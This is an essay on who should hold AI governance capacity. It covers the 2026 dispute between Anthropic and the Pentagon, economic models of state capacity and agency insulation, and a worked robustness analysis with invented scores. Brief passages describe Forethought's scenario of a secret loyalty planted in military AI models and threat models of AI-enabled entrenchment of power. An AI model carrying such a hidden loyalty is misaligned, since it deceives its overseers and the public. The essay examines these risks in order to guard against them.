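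This scenario depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking, and on heavily automated armed forces. Forethought judged in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing. The report describes scenarios but gives no probability for them, so it is better evidence that company leaders are a danger than of how they rank against other dangers.

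Forethought also recommends checks on the state. It wants technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and representatives of all the major parties to know what the strongest models can do. It advises against merging AI development into one national project unless other risks make that necessary. A single project would have no rival with comparable technology to check its models, and whoever ran it would have an enormous advantage over everyone else.

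CAISI would be poorly placed to catch this plot, because it begins with models that a company uses internally and does not have to hand over. To find a hidden loyalty, auditors would ideally have access to the model's training data, code and inner workings. The danger from companies is therefore a reason to create a much more intrusive testing body than the present one, but that body would also be much more useful to someone trying to entrench themselves in power.

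### The case for checking both

Dario Amodei, who runs one of the companies Forethought has in mind, worries in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He cites Britain's East India Company and the big American firms of the late nineteenth century as examples of companies that captured a state or began to act like one.

Amodei proposes compulsory outside testing for models above a compute threshold, and a government power to block those that present unacceptable risks. To limit misuse, he would confine the power to four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. He also wants protection against political favouritism. These limits partly answer Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that terms such as "catastrophic risk" can mean whatever a leader wants. An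 official would find it hard, for example, to use the biological weapons category to block a model that criticises tariffs. But "loss of control" is looser, and a hostile official might apply it to a model that refuses government orders.

Amodei published his proposal in June 2026, the same month as the export controls on his company's models. Those controls support his argument for a narrower power, because officials who lacked one used a broader law without the limits he proposed. But they do not show that officials would give up the broader law if they had the narrower power. Congress would have to say that the new procedure replaces the old powers for this purpose, or a hostile official could choose between them.

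His limits on the state include a domestic ban on fully autonomous weapons and a rule that such weapons elsewhere must respond to courts and legislatures, perhaps through an "off switch" under judicial control. He also wants anyone facing a government lawsuit or penalty to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. As a limit on companies, he cites Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission. Outsiders have less reason to be reassured, because the trust is an arrangement inside the company.

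Robert Wiblin defends a similar position from outside the industry. He wants public oversight of frontier AI, but thinks it is acceptable for a company to refuse to sell the government a product for purposes the company objects to. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, considers Anthropic's resistance "misaligned with reality". He argues that a company that compares its product to nuclear weapons is building a rival to the state, and that no state will tolerate that. Wiblin replies that Thompson may be correctly predicting what powerful governments do, but that this does not make their actions right.

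Wiblin also thinks the prediction fits the Anthropic case badly. A government that feared private superweapons would presumably have made rules for the whole industry, worked to keep the designs from leaking to China and asked Congress for new powers. By March 2026 the administration had instead punished Anthropic, the company that had done most to warn it, and accepted from OpenAI much the same termination terms it had found intolerable from Anthropic. This is fair evidence that fear of corporate power did not drive the designation, but weaker evidence about later decisions, because the administration had begun testing and controlling other companies' models by the summer.

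Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, objects that a supplier with a say over how the military uses its products is making decisions that belong to elected leaders. Even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian. Wiblin accepts that this is a practical reason for the Pentagon to find another supplier, but he denies that democracy obliges people to work on projects they think are wrong. He also cites a poll in which nearly twice as many Americans favoured letting AI companies restrict military use as favoured letting the military use the tools however it wants. The poll shows that the restrictions were popular, but it doesn't settle whether a company should set them.

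### Several companies against one state

Patel accepts that private companies are not ideal guardians of AI, but expects the government to be worse. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compares AI to industrialisation rather than to the atomic bomb. The industrial revolution also produced terrible weapons, and free countries responded by restricting particular weapons without giving the state control of every factory. A customer who dislikes one company's model can switch to another with different values far more easily than anyone can switch governments. A government also already has a monopoly on legal violence, which obedient AI workers would strengthen.

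This argument needs several companies with roughly equal models, and Patel makes an exception for a single dominant company. In August 2026 he interviewed the chip analyst Dylan Patel for *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026). They discussed how Anthropic and OpenAI are on track to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years, because the two companies earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. Neither man could say whether anything would counter the pressure towards centralisation.

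That is a forecast, but it weakens the premise Patel relied on in March. His choice between many companies and one state may become a choice between two companies and one state. Two rivals are still better than one, but a customer who disliked both companies' terms would have no good alternative, and two chief executives could reach an agreement much more easily than ten could.

Competition protects people from companies better than it protects them from the state. Patel points out that officials have a short list of targets when only a few companies lead, but that they can get help even more easily when there are many, since one will agree. If three companies refuse to build a surveillance system, the government can go to a fourth or wait a year for a free model that is good enough.

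Companies that ask for regulation may benefit from it themselves. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, warned in September that safety rules sought by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His warning is more credible because he has a stake in Anthropic and might profit from such rules, though he also has other technology investments to protect. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), an opinion piece for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, goes further and accuses Anthropic of rigging the industry's rules, partly by casting suspicion on the open-weight models that compete with its own.

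Wilcox cites lobbying and the hiring of former officials, but we would expect both from a company that believes its own warnings as well as from one that wants to hobble its rivals. Looking at who gains or loses from each rule is more informative. A costly test for every model would favour rich companies over small ones, while a test only for models above a high compute threshold would fall mostly on Anthropic and its biggest rivals. A ban on open-weight models would help Anthropic however dangerous those models are. An incident-reporting law exposes Anthropic's own failures, so self-interest explains its support for that law less well. Knowing who gains or loses doesn't settle whether a rule is good for the public, since a rule can benefit the public and still be profitable for the company that proposed it.

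### Powers and data the government already has

Much of the state's power to coerce does not depend on AI expertise, so denying it new capacity would limit coercion less than supporters of denial usually hope. Patel notes that federal officials control permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforce antitrust law, and buy from the technology companies that Anthropic relies on for chips and money. They could make it an unspoken condition of their contracts that these companies drop Anthropic.

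The state also has data it has lacked the staff to use. McKenzie says in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that American banks send about 4 million suspicious activity reports a year to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime office, which reads almost none of them. Immigration agents search the database of these reports about a million times a year. Cheap AI could read every report and match it to the records that agencies already buy from private firms.

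The government doesn't need Claude for this work. Schneier (2026) points out in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, whose makers cannot withdraw them. Patel expects such models to be capable of mass surveillance by 2028 at the latest. A company's refusal may therefore delay a determined government by only a year or two, although the public argument it starts could lead to a law in that time.

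This suggests a third position, that a state denied expertise will still use coercion, but without the knowledge to use it well. The events of 2026 mostly support this. The Pentagon defended Anthropic's designation with a warning about back doors that it later had to drop, and the Commerce Department responded to a jailbreak with a rule about users' nationality.

But better expertise might not have changed either decision. If Hegseth mainly wanted Anthropic to accept his terms, an accurate briefing would have removed one of his reasons but not his main motive. In June, officials apparently paid little attention to CAISI's test. A knowledgeable office improves decisions only if the officials with the power to coerce have to listen to it.

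A hostile government with good information could also have done things this one couldn't. It could have based the March memo on a real weakness from a test report. Judge Lin would still have considered Hegseth's posts and the missing hearing, but the government would not have had to abandon one of its main technical arguments. It could have compared jailbreaks across companies, acted only on Anthropic's and kept the other results secret. With records of training runs, it could have held up the company's next model when a delay would hurt it most. It could also have tested other models to find the best one for the surveillance work Anthropic refused to do.

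A more precise order would have made misuse easier to get away with. The June order affected so many people that nobody could miss it, and hospitals and banks had reason to complain alongside Anthropic. An informed official could have cut off one newspaper or one campaign group and left everyone else alone. Officials' ignorance therefore gave the public a little protection, but it also meant that thousands of uninvolved customers lost a product they relied on.

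Even without funding for CAISI, the government would still have learned about AI through the National Security Agency, which has expert staff and its own role in testing. Without a civilian office, much of the state's knowledge of AI would be in an intelligence agency that publishes very little. Anyone who fears a racer or an entrencher should find that worse than a Commerce Department office that at least used to publish reports.

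### Courts, states, foreign institutes, insurers and universities

Society could also put some capacity outside both Washington and the companies. An outsider needs access to learn what is going on and power to make somebody change course, but few outsiders have much of both.

| Holder | Access | Force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Evidence from both sides of a lawsuit | Orders that bind officials and companies | Someone has to sue, and an emergency order may end first |
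| US states | Incident reports and subpoenas | Fines and lawsuits | Congress can override their AI laws |
| Foreign institutes | Unreleased models, if companies share them | Usually none | Washington can cut off their access |
| Insurers | Whatever a customer must reveal to get cover | Higher premiums or a refusal to insure | A rich company can do without insurance |
| Universities | Open-weight models and public services | Publication | They have little compute, and many need federal grants |

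Courts come closest to checking the power of both the government and AI companies. Judge Lin blocked a federal order, and another judge could hold Anthropic liable for harm that its models cause. But judges depend on the parties for technical evidence, and they would fall further behind if officials used AI to produce decisions and legal arguments faster than anyone could review them. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher argues that new laws will not be enough to control an executive branch with superintelligent AI, and that legislators and judges should use AI to expand their own oversight while humans stay in charge. That would help with the volume of work, but it would also give the companies that supply the AI some influence over the people who judge them, so courts would be wise to buy from more than one company.

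American states can act when the federal government won't. Anthropic supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, and those laws bind it whichever party holds the White House. Patel calls the company naive for opposing a federal moratorium on state AI laws, because he expects states to abuse such laws too. Each state is another possible controller. An entrencher in one state could harass a company that does business there, but would find it hard to control AI across the whole country.

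The UK AI Security Institute has better access than most outsiders, but it depends on American law as well as the companies' goodwill. The June order barred foreign nationals, including British testers, from two models. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can fine companies that sell in Europe, though a company could respond by keeping a model off the European market.

Insurers and universities are better able to restrain a careless company than a hostile government. An insurer that covers hospitals can demand evidence that an AI product is safe before agreeing to pay for its mistakes, and a university can test the product and publish the result. Neither has access to a model that a company uses only internally. An insurer cannot put pressure on the Pentagon by raising premiums, and a university that embarrasses a vindictive administration may lose its grants.

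These outsiders can do more together, because one may have the access that another needs. A British test could give a California prosecutor grounds for a subpoena, and documents from that case could help an insurer set its price. But much of what the public learned in 2026 came from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Lin saw the Pentagon's memo because Anthropic sued. If a president and the leading developer were working together, the developer would have no reason to sue or to share its models with the British, and the government could classify whatever it liked.

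Forethought's proposal to inform legislators from every major party would help in that case, as long as neither the president nor the company could withdraw the legislators' access. California's reporting law does something similar on a small scale. Unless Congress overrides the law, a developer has to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident even if it has good relations with the federal government.

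## How the prospect of losing office changes what governments build

Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed California's AI reporting law, leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will control the emergency office that receives the reports. Most people who build governance capacity in a democracy will likewise hand it to a successor, because institutions take years to build and elections come sooner. A politician who expects to lose may decide to build nothing, or may restrict an agency with so many rules that the winner can do little with it.

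### Paying for a tool that a rival may use

The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson have modelled this decision for tax collection, most clearly in their lectures *Pillars of Prosperity* (2010). In their model, a country has two groups of equal size, one of which governs. That group can spend money now on tax inspectors and records so that whoever governs next can raise more revenue. Tax inspectors are a fair stand-in for a compute registry because both give whoever controls them more options without determining how those options will be used.

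The decision depends on these numbers:

- g is the chance that the governing group loses power before the next period.
- t is the share of any handouts that the country's institutions reserve for the opposition, from 0 to one half.
- f is the chance that something like a war makes both groups want the revenue spent on a public good, and a is what each dollar spent on that good is worth to them.

If no such need arises, the government hands the money out. A tax of one dollar a head on everybody pays for two dollars a head if only half the population receives it. Members of the group in power therefore get 2(1 − t) each, and members of the other group get 2t. Today's governing group doesn't know which of these it will receive, so it values a dollar of future revenue at

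V = f · a + (1 − f) · 2[(1 − t)(1 − g) + t · g].

The group's own members also pay the tax, a dollar each. The group therefore builds capacity only if V is greater than 1, and stops when the next improvement would cost more than it brings in.

| Chance of losing office (g) | Weak checks (t = 0.1), no shared need (f = 0) | Strong checks (t = 0.5), no shared need (f = 0) | Weak checks, some shared need (f = 0.25, a = 3) | Strong checks, some shared need (f = 0.25, a = 3) |
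|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.50 |

With weak checks and no shared need, a secure government values a future dollar at $1.64, so it builds capacity. A government with an even chance of losing office expects to get back exactly what its members pay in, so it stops building. At a 90 per cent chance of losing office, a future dollar is worth 36 cents to the government because most of the money would go to its opponents.

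Strong checks remove this effect. When t is one half, each group gets a dollar a head no matter who governs, and V becomes 1 + f(a − 1), which does not depend on g. The government then builds capacity if the country is likely to need the revenue for something worthwhile, whatever its own chances at the next election.

Stronger checks don't always lead to more building, because raising t increases V only when g is above one half. A government that expects to lose office welcomes protection it will soon need, while a secure one sees its handouts shrink and has less reason to hire inspectors. Besley and Persson therefore describe the effect of checks on investment as uncertain in this simple version of the model.

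### What suits the incumbent and what suits the public

V is the value of capacity to the people in power, which can be very different from its value to the public. When a secure government with weak checks values a future dollar at $1.64, the same calculation gives 36 cents for the opposition. After paying a dollar in tax, the government's group expects to gain 64 cents and the opposition expects to lose 64 cents. The public as a whole gets nothing in return for the cost of the inspectors, so in this case it is better off if the government doesn't build the capacity.

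An incumbent can also build too little. Suppose the government can always spend revenue on a public good that gives everybody $1.20 of benefit per dollar. A planner who cared equally about both groups would build capacity to pay for it. But with t at 0.1, any government would rather hand the money out, because its own supporters then get $1.80 a head. A secure government builds more than the planner would, to benefit its supporters, and one that is almost sure to lose office builds nothing.

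Besley and Persson call these outcomes a redistributive state and a weak state. In a common-interest state, revenue pays for public goods whichever group governs. Both groups in a weak state would do better if they agreed to build capacity and limit handouts, but neither can trust the other to keep the agreement after winning. Investors in Weingast's work similarly can't trust a ruler who is free to confiscate. Capacity in a weak state may even shrink, because nobody wants to pay to maintain it.

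This suggests that where checks are weak, an entrencher who is confident of staying in power has a strong reason to build AI governance capacity, while a steward who expects to lose office has a weak one. If so, the governments that build the most discretionary capacity will tend to be those that expect to keep using it.

Whether a government builds a capacity also depends on what the capacity does. In a fuller version of the model, Besley and Persson add courts and property registers, which raise people's incomes directly. A government may build these even when V is below 1, since its supporters benefit from a working court while their party is in opposition. An AI testing office with a duty to publish is like a court, because hospitals get its warnings whoever is president. A testing office that reports only to the president is more like the tax inspectors, and a party that expects to lose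 has less reason to pay for it.

### Agencies that their founders make rigid

The governments in Besley and Persson's model cannot write rules that bind their successors. The political scientist Terry Moe argued around 1990 that American interest groups routinely write such rules, and that this is why so many public agencies work badly. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) sets out Moe's argument and then tests its logic with two formal games.

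A group that wins a new agency, in Moe's words, "does not own what it creates". Its opponents may take over the agency after the next election and use it for their own ends. The founders therefore insulate it with rules that make it harder for later politicians to redirect. They write detailed procedures into the statute, insist on professional staff who will defend their own independence, limit political oversight, place the agency under a friendly department and give judges more say. Moe thought that nobody who cared only about effectiveness would design an organisation like this. The founders accept a slower and clumsier agency because they fear what a more capable one would do under someone else's control.

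Opponents further weaken an agency while the bill creating it is going through. Moe's example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Labour groups had to concede parts of its design to business, including the creation of a separate research institute, and he thought these concessions crippled the agency.

Insulation of this kind suits the American system, where many people can block a new law, which makes it hard to create an agency by statute but also hard to abolish one. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, a new majority can repeal the rules, so Moe and Michael Caldwell thought that writing them would achieve little. The Biden administration set up CAISI without a statute, so it never had this protection, and the next administration could redirect it without going to Congress.

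### Which groups insulate, and when

Moe treated uncertainty about elections as a constant that pushes every group towards insulation. De Figueiredo noticed that Moe's main examples, environmentalists with the Environmental Protection Agency and consumer groups with the Consumer Product Safety Commission, were groups that seldom held power. A group that usually holds power might behave differently.

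In his simpler game, nobody can insulate anything. Two parties each have a programme, and whichever wins an election runs its own and can scrap its rival's. A party gets 1 in a year when only its own programme is running, 0 when only its rival's is, and b when both are. Each year counts for d times as much as the year before. Suppose each party leaves the other's programme alone until the other breaks the truce, after which both scrap whatever they can. Keeping the truce brings b every year. Breaking it brings 1 now, and 1 again only in the years when the party is in power. The truce is therefore worth keeping if

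b ≥ 1 − d × (the party's chance of losing each election).

With d at 0.9 and evenly matched parties, the truce holds only if b is at least 0.55. A party that wins nine elections in ten has little to fear from retaliation, so it keeps the truce only if b is at least 0.91. Uncertainty about who will win therefore makes restraint easier, which is the opposite of what Moe's argument suggests.

In De Figueiredo's other game, a party can protect its programme permanently the first time it wins, but doing so makes the programme less valuable in every later year. If d is 0.9, b is 0.5, and the rival scraps any unprotected programme but does not protect its own, his payoffs imply that a party that wins one election in ten will protect its programme even if this destroys two-thirds of the programme's value. A party that wins half the time will accept a loss of up to about 29 per cent, and one that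 wins nine times in ten will accept less than 5 per cent.

De Figueiredo concludes that electorally weak groups are the most likely to insulate. As elections become closer, it becomes more common for both sides to insulate or for neither to, depending on the drawbacks of doing so. He also points out that insulation makes weak groups' agencies perform worse, which unfairly seems to confirm that these groups are bad at governing.

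People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI could easily end up in this position. If they get one brief period of influence, they will want to lock in as much as they can, and the testing body they create may be weaker than one designed by people who cared less about it but were more confident of keeping their influence.

### What the evidence supports

The evidence is much thinner than the theory. Besley and Persson compared countries' average tax revenue as a share of national income from 1975 to 2000 with their political histories back to the early nineteenth century. Countries that had spent more years in foreign wars tended to have more state capacity, and so did countries with a longer history of parliamentary democracy. The results were similar for strong constraints on the executive. These patterns fit the theory's claims about shared needs and checks on the executive.

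Besley and Persson measured political instability by how open and competitive the selection of leaders had been, which is different from an incumbent's chance of losing, so their results bear less directly on turnover. Japan, for example, held competitive elections throughout the decades after 1955, but the Liberal Democrats kept winning them until the 1990s.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. *The Origins of State Capacity*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, claims only that some correlations across countries are consistent with the theory. Besley and Persson (2009), in *State Capacity, Conflict and Development*, plot taxation against property rights and income, and warn that there is no good reason to treat the correlations as causal. A country's early history could have produced both its strong legislature and its tax office.

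Moe based his argument about agency design on selected cases, and de Figueiredo illustrated his game-theoretic models with the histories of radio regulation and tariffs. Neither approach can measure how much more rigid an agency becomes when its founders' chance of losing power rises from 30 to 60 per cent. To estimate that, researchers could take the agencies that Congress created over several decades, count the restrictions in each founding statute and compare the counts with how likely forecasters at the time thought the governing party was to lose power. Even a good estimate from labour and environmental agencies might not apply to AI.

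### Where AI fits the models and where it breaks them

The part about shared needs seems to apply best to AI. In the table above, a one-in-four chance of a serious common need is just enough to make a government with weak checks build capacity, even when it has a 90 per cent chance of losing office. If both American parties believed that AI could cause a catastrophe, each would have a reason to build capacity that the other might inherit. At present they agree more readily about China. That may help explain why chip tracking has advanced further in Congress than a statute for CAISI, although chip tracking can also build on export law.

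In Besley and Persson's model, a government invests now and gets nothing until the next period. That is roughly true of a reporting channel that takes years to earn people's trust, but a president can use an emergency power on the day it is granted. A government that doubts it will survive the next election should therefore prefer emergency powers to slower institutions, and those powers are also the tools that keep nearly all their value for whoever takes office next.

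Rigid design is a bigger handicap in AI than in most fields. In De Figueiredo's model, insulating a programme reduces its value by the same fraction every year, but in AI the loss probably grows. A compute threshold written into a statute would catch fewer of the dangerous models as algorithms improved, and the obstacles that protected the law from repeal by a hostile majority would also stop a friendly one from updating it. Biden's executive order on AI avoided this problem by making its thresholds adjustable, but his successor was free to revoke the order. A duty to publish test results would go out of date more slowly than a numerical threshold or a list of dangerous abilities, so founders would lose less by making it hard to change.

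The models fit worst when the capacity itself affects who wins the next election, because both calculations above treat the chance of losing office as fixed. With weak checks and no shared need, a government with a 50 per cent chance of losing has V = 1.00 and doesn't build. But if the new capacity would let it watch its opponents and cut its chance of losing to 10 per cent, V rises to 1.64 and building becomes worthwhile. The fear of losing office that discouraged the government from hiring tax inspectors then gives it a reason to build.

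Besley and Persson allow for something like this in a version of their model where the government and the opposition can both invest in violence, which can lead to peace, repression or civil war. Advanced AI could go further if, as Forethought fears, it can replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler now needs. Once g falls to zero, V is 2(1 − t) when there is no shared need, and only the checks behind t limit what the ruler can take. The truce between de Figueiredo's parties also collapses, because a party that cannot lose need not fear retaliation. Insulation wouldn't help much, since it depends on judges and legislators whom such a ruler might no longer have to obey.

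## Putting the controller into the robustness screen

The governments in Besley and Persson's model decide what to build by asking who will hold office next. An analyst can ask the same question on the public's behalf. In the usual robustness screen each option gets a score V(option, scenario), where V measures how well the public does. Adding the controller turns this into

V(option, scenario, controller).

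The decision rules work as before if we treat each scenario-controller pair as a separate case. Two scenarios and three controllers make six cases.

Some scenario planners already vary something similar. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Hua and Belfield of how well the EU could enforce its competition law as AI develops. Two of the study's variables describe the organisations that the law would have to restrain: the number of leading AI developers, and whether they are companies or states. The study has no variable for who runs the competition authority.

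Hua and Belfield's variables allowed 486 combinations, too many to assess by hand, so they mostly examined one variable at a time. Convergence Analysis points out that this misses effects that appear only when two variables change together. Such effects are likely here, because fast progress should make governance capacity more valuable if a steward controls it and more dangerous if an entrencher does.

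### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. A government can choose unrestricted capacity, restricted capacity or no new capacity. The unrestricted version is a testing office and a chip registry whose officials have wide discretion to act on what they find. The restricted version has the same staff and data, but the law limits what officials may do with them. Scores are measured against a steward with no new capacity, which counts as zero in both scenarios.

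| Option | Steward, fast | Steward, slow | Racer, fast | Racer, slow | Entrencher, fast | Entrencher, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capacity | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1 | −8 | −6 |
| Unrestricted capacity | 10 | 6 | −5 | −2 | −20 | −15 |
| Restricted capacity | 7 | 4 | −2 | 0 | −11 | −8 |

The top row is negative under a racer or an entrencher because a government without new AI capacity still has its older powers and data. Restrictions lower the score under a steward by two or three points, since they will sometimes delay a useful action, but they raise it under an entrencher by seven or nine points.

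A planner who assumes the controller will be a steward considers only the first two columns of scores. Unrestricted capacity has the best score in both, so every decision rule selects it. The regrets across all six cases are as follows.

| Option | Steward, fast | Steward, slow | Racer, fast | Racer, slow | Entrencher, fast | Entrencher, slow | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capacity | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
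| Unrestricted capacity | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Restricted capacity | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Restricted capacity wins easily, although it is not the best option under either a steward or an entrencher. But the rule can select it only if the analyst includes it in the comparison. If the analyst compares only no capacity and unrestricted capacity, their largest regrets are 10 and 12, so the rule selects no capacity. A debate about whether to build an agency can therefore end in a worse choice if it leaves out the restricted version.

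Maximin changes the choice again, to the no-capacity option, because its worst score is −8, compared with −20 and −11 for the other two. Water planners also have trouble choosing a rule. *How should diverse stakeholder interests shape evaluations of complex water resources systems*, which examines a huge water-transfer project in southern India, notes that people with different interests and attitudes to risk struggle to agree on a measure of robustness. AI policy analysts should at least show the results under more than one rule.

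### Where the best choice changes

The expected-value rule needs probabilities. Give fast and slow progress equal odds whoever is in control, put the chance of a racer at 30 per cent, and call the chance of an entrencher e. The chance of a steward is then 0.7 − e. Averaging each controller's two scores and weighting them by these chances gives

- no capacity: −0.6 − 7e
- unrestricted capacity: 4.55 − 25.5e
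- restricted capacity: 3.55 − 15e

Unrestricted capacity is best while e is below about 9.5 per cent. Restricted capacity is best from there to about 52 per cent, and building nothing is best above that. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-eight chance of an entrencher should therefore prefer restrictions, even though a steward is more likely than the other two controllers combined.

The best option also depends on the chance of a racer. If there is no chance of one, unrestricted capacity is best until e reaches about 24 per cent. If the chance is above 50 per cent, restricted capacity beats unrestricted capacity even with no chance of an entrencher.

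These thresholds depend on the scores, which critics can dispute. Winter and Bullock argue that many policies would help a government protect its citizens without equally increasing its power to threaten them. In this example, their claim concerns the scores in the entrencher columns. If unrestricted capacity averaged −12 under an entrencher instead of −17.5, it would remain the best choice until e reached 20 per cent. A testing office alone might well deserve the milder score, while a registry combined with the power to shut down data centres might deserve a worse one.

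It helps to name an action before scoring a cell. For controls built into AI chips, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists surveillance of legitimate research, suppression of commercial competitors and politically motivated denial of compute. An analyst can ask how much each would harm the public and whether a given tool makes it possible. The same exercise shows how flexible regulation can be misused. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers have the resources to act early and at scale, and that regulation respond quickly to changing conditions. That speed could help a steward contain a dangerous model, but it could also let an entrencher act against a critic before a court intervenes.

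### If an entrencher would build it anyway

So far the example has assumed that if today's government builds nothing, its successors build nothing either. But an entrencher who wants a registry can create one. Suppose this would happen half the time. The score for no capacity under an entrencher is then halfway between −7 and −17.5, or −12.25, and the expected value of no capacity becomes −0.6 − 12.25e. The value of e at which unrestricted capacity stops beating no capacity rises from about 28 per cent to 39 per cent, because refusing to build now prevents less harm.

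The argument for building early limits how far anyone can rely on replacement. If institutions take years to build, as Winter and Bullock assume, an entrencher who inherits nothing will also need years, and a government that builds early saves him that time. An advocate therefore cannot claim both that a steward would be helpless without a head start and that an entrencher would hardly need one. Both can still be partly true, because an entrencher who only wants a pretext for blocking a critic's model does not need good testing.

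An entrencher may also remove the restrictions. Posner and Vermeule, two American law professors, imagine a paper that starts from the premise that all officials are ambitious for power and then proposes rules for judges to adopt. Judges are officials too, so the proposal depends on people who, on its own premise, can't be trusted. Vermeule (2012), in *Precautionary Principles in Constitutional Law*, finds a similar complaint among early defenders of American national power, who argued that precautions against abuse might be futile.

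The restricted row has this weakness because its scores of −11 and −8 hold only if somebody enforces the limits against an entrencher. If he removes the limits half the time, restricted capacity averages −13.5 under him instead of −9.5. The thresholds then depend on both the chance that the controller is an entrencher and the chance that an entrencher removes the limits.

| Chance he builds the capacity if there is none | Chance he removes the restrictions | Unrestricted is best below | Restricted is best from there up to |
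|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.5% | 52% |
| 50% | 0 | 9.5% | 70%, the highest e can be |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 15% | 61% |

Weak restrictions raise the lower end and lower the upper end of the range in which restricted capacity is the best option. They hinder a steward as much as strong ones do but protect the public less. The second row is probably the least realistic, because an entrencher with enough support to build a registry from nothing could usually remove a few limits from an existing one.

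### When capacity changes who takes power

The chance that an entrencher holds office may depend on what the government builds. A powerful registry makes office more attractive to people who want to misuse the registry, and an incumbent can use it to stay in office. Convergence Analysis observes that one actor may be able to change what another must treat as fixed. For example, a civil servant drafting an AI law has to take the next election result as given, but the party in power can try to change it.

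A small change in the chance of an entrencher can change the decision. When that chance is 5 per cent, unrestricted capacity scores about 3.3 and restricted capacity 2.8. If unrestricted capacity raises the chance of an entrencher and lowers the chance of a steward by the same amount, while restricted capacity changes neither, a rise of just under two percentage points makes the two options equal. Nobody can measure the chance of an entrencher that precisely, so a narrow lead for unrestricted capacity should give little reassurance.

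Governance capacity could also stop someone from taking control and entrenching themselves. For example, a good testing body might stop the chief executive in Forethought's scenario from planting a secret loyalty in military AI. An analyst should therefore estimate the effect of each tool rather than assume that they all shift the risk in the same direction.

Irreversible harm is harder to score. The −20 for an entrencher with unrestricted capacity in fast progress could stand for a bad decade that ends at an election. Suppose instead there is a one-in-ten chance that he can never be removed, and the analyst scores permanent rule at −1,000. The cell falls to −118, and restricted capacity becomes the better choice once e passes 1.7 per cent, provided restricted capacity carries no risk of permanent rule. If permanent rule is scored at −10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.2 per cent, so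 the decision depends almost entirely on a score that nobody can defend.

Leaving that number out doesn't solve the problem either. In Vermeule's summary, the best case for constitutional precautions is that it may be too late to act once an abuse has happened, and that in the extreme case the abuse prevents its own correction. A government that has captured the courts and the election authority would fit that description.

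### Ranges, vetoes and opposing reviewers

The chance that a president will turn out to be an entrencher is a clear case of deep uncertainty. Republicans and Democrats will give very different figures for the same president, and some will choose the figure that supports the policy they already want.

They may also disagree about the scores. The racer columns are based on the assumption that racing harms the public, but someone who thinks falling behind China is the greatest danger could reasonably give a racer with unrestricted capacity an average of 4 instead of −3.5. With everything else unchanged, unrestricted capacity is then best until the entrencher's chance reaches about 31 per cent. An analysis should show this disagreement, since many elected officials think falling behind China is the greatest danger.

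One remedy is to use ranges. Suppose reviewers put the chance of a racer between 20 and 40 per cent and the chance of an entrencher between 5 and 20 per cent. Restricted capacity beats no capacity at every point in those ranges. It scores about 1.0 point lower than unrestricted capacity when both chances are lowest and 1.6 points higher when both are highest. The reviewers can therefore agree to build some capacity and argue only about the restrictions. But ranges are useful only if they are narrow enough to rule out at least one option. If a reviewer insists that the chance of an entrencher could be anywhere from zero to 70 per cent, all three options can remain in contention.

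A veto for irreversible harm rejects an option, whatever its average score, if the option opens a credible path to harm that nobody could later undo. This avoids having to put a number on how bad permanent rule would be. Deciding what counts as credible is difficult, because anyone can invent a path from a chip registry to dictatorship. Under a useful standard from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a claim that concentrated power leads to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. That explanation would be hard to write for a testing office that only publishes reports, and easier for a power to switch off any customer's chips in secret, particularly if the police and the army already depended on AI.

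The veto must also apply to the option of building nothing. If nobody tests a dangerous model, people might lose control of it for good, and the zero assigned to a steward without capacity doesn't account for that possibility. Writing about precaution in general, Winter and Bullock accept that even a small chance of an infinite loss can outweigh a large finite benefit, but they doubt that AI's risks are any "more infinite" than its benefits, which might include preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. If the veto rules out every option, analysts have to go back to comparing probabilities. The veto works best as a reason to redesign one feature, such as secret shutdowns, while keeping the rest of the tool.

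The most direct remedy for partisan estimates is to use reviewers from opposing parties. Suppose each party puts the chance of an entrencher at 3 per cent when its own candidate is president and at 30 per cent when the other party's is. They will disagree about whether the capacity needs restrictions under the current president, but they may agree about the next 20 years. If each party expects to hold the presidency half the time, both will put the average chance at 16.5 per cent. If the chance of a racer is still 30 per cent, restricted capacity is then the better option on both parties' estimates.

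This agreement depends on turnover. A party that expects to hold office nine years in ten calculates an average of 5.7 per cent and prefers unrestricted capacity. Its opponent, using the same electoral forecast, calculates 27.3 per cent and prefers restrictions. Reviewers should therefore state their forecast of who will govern separately from their opinion of each party.

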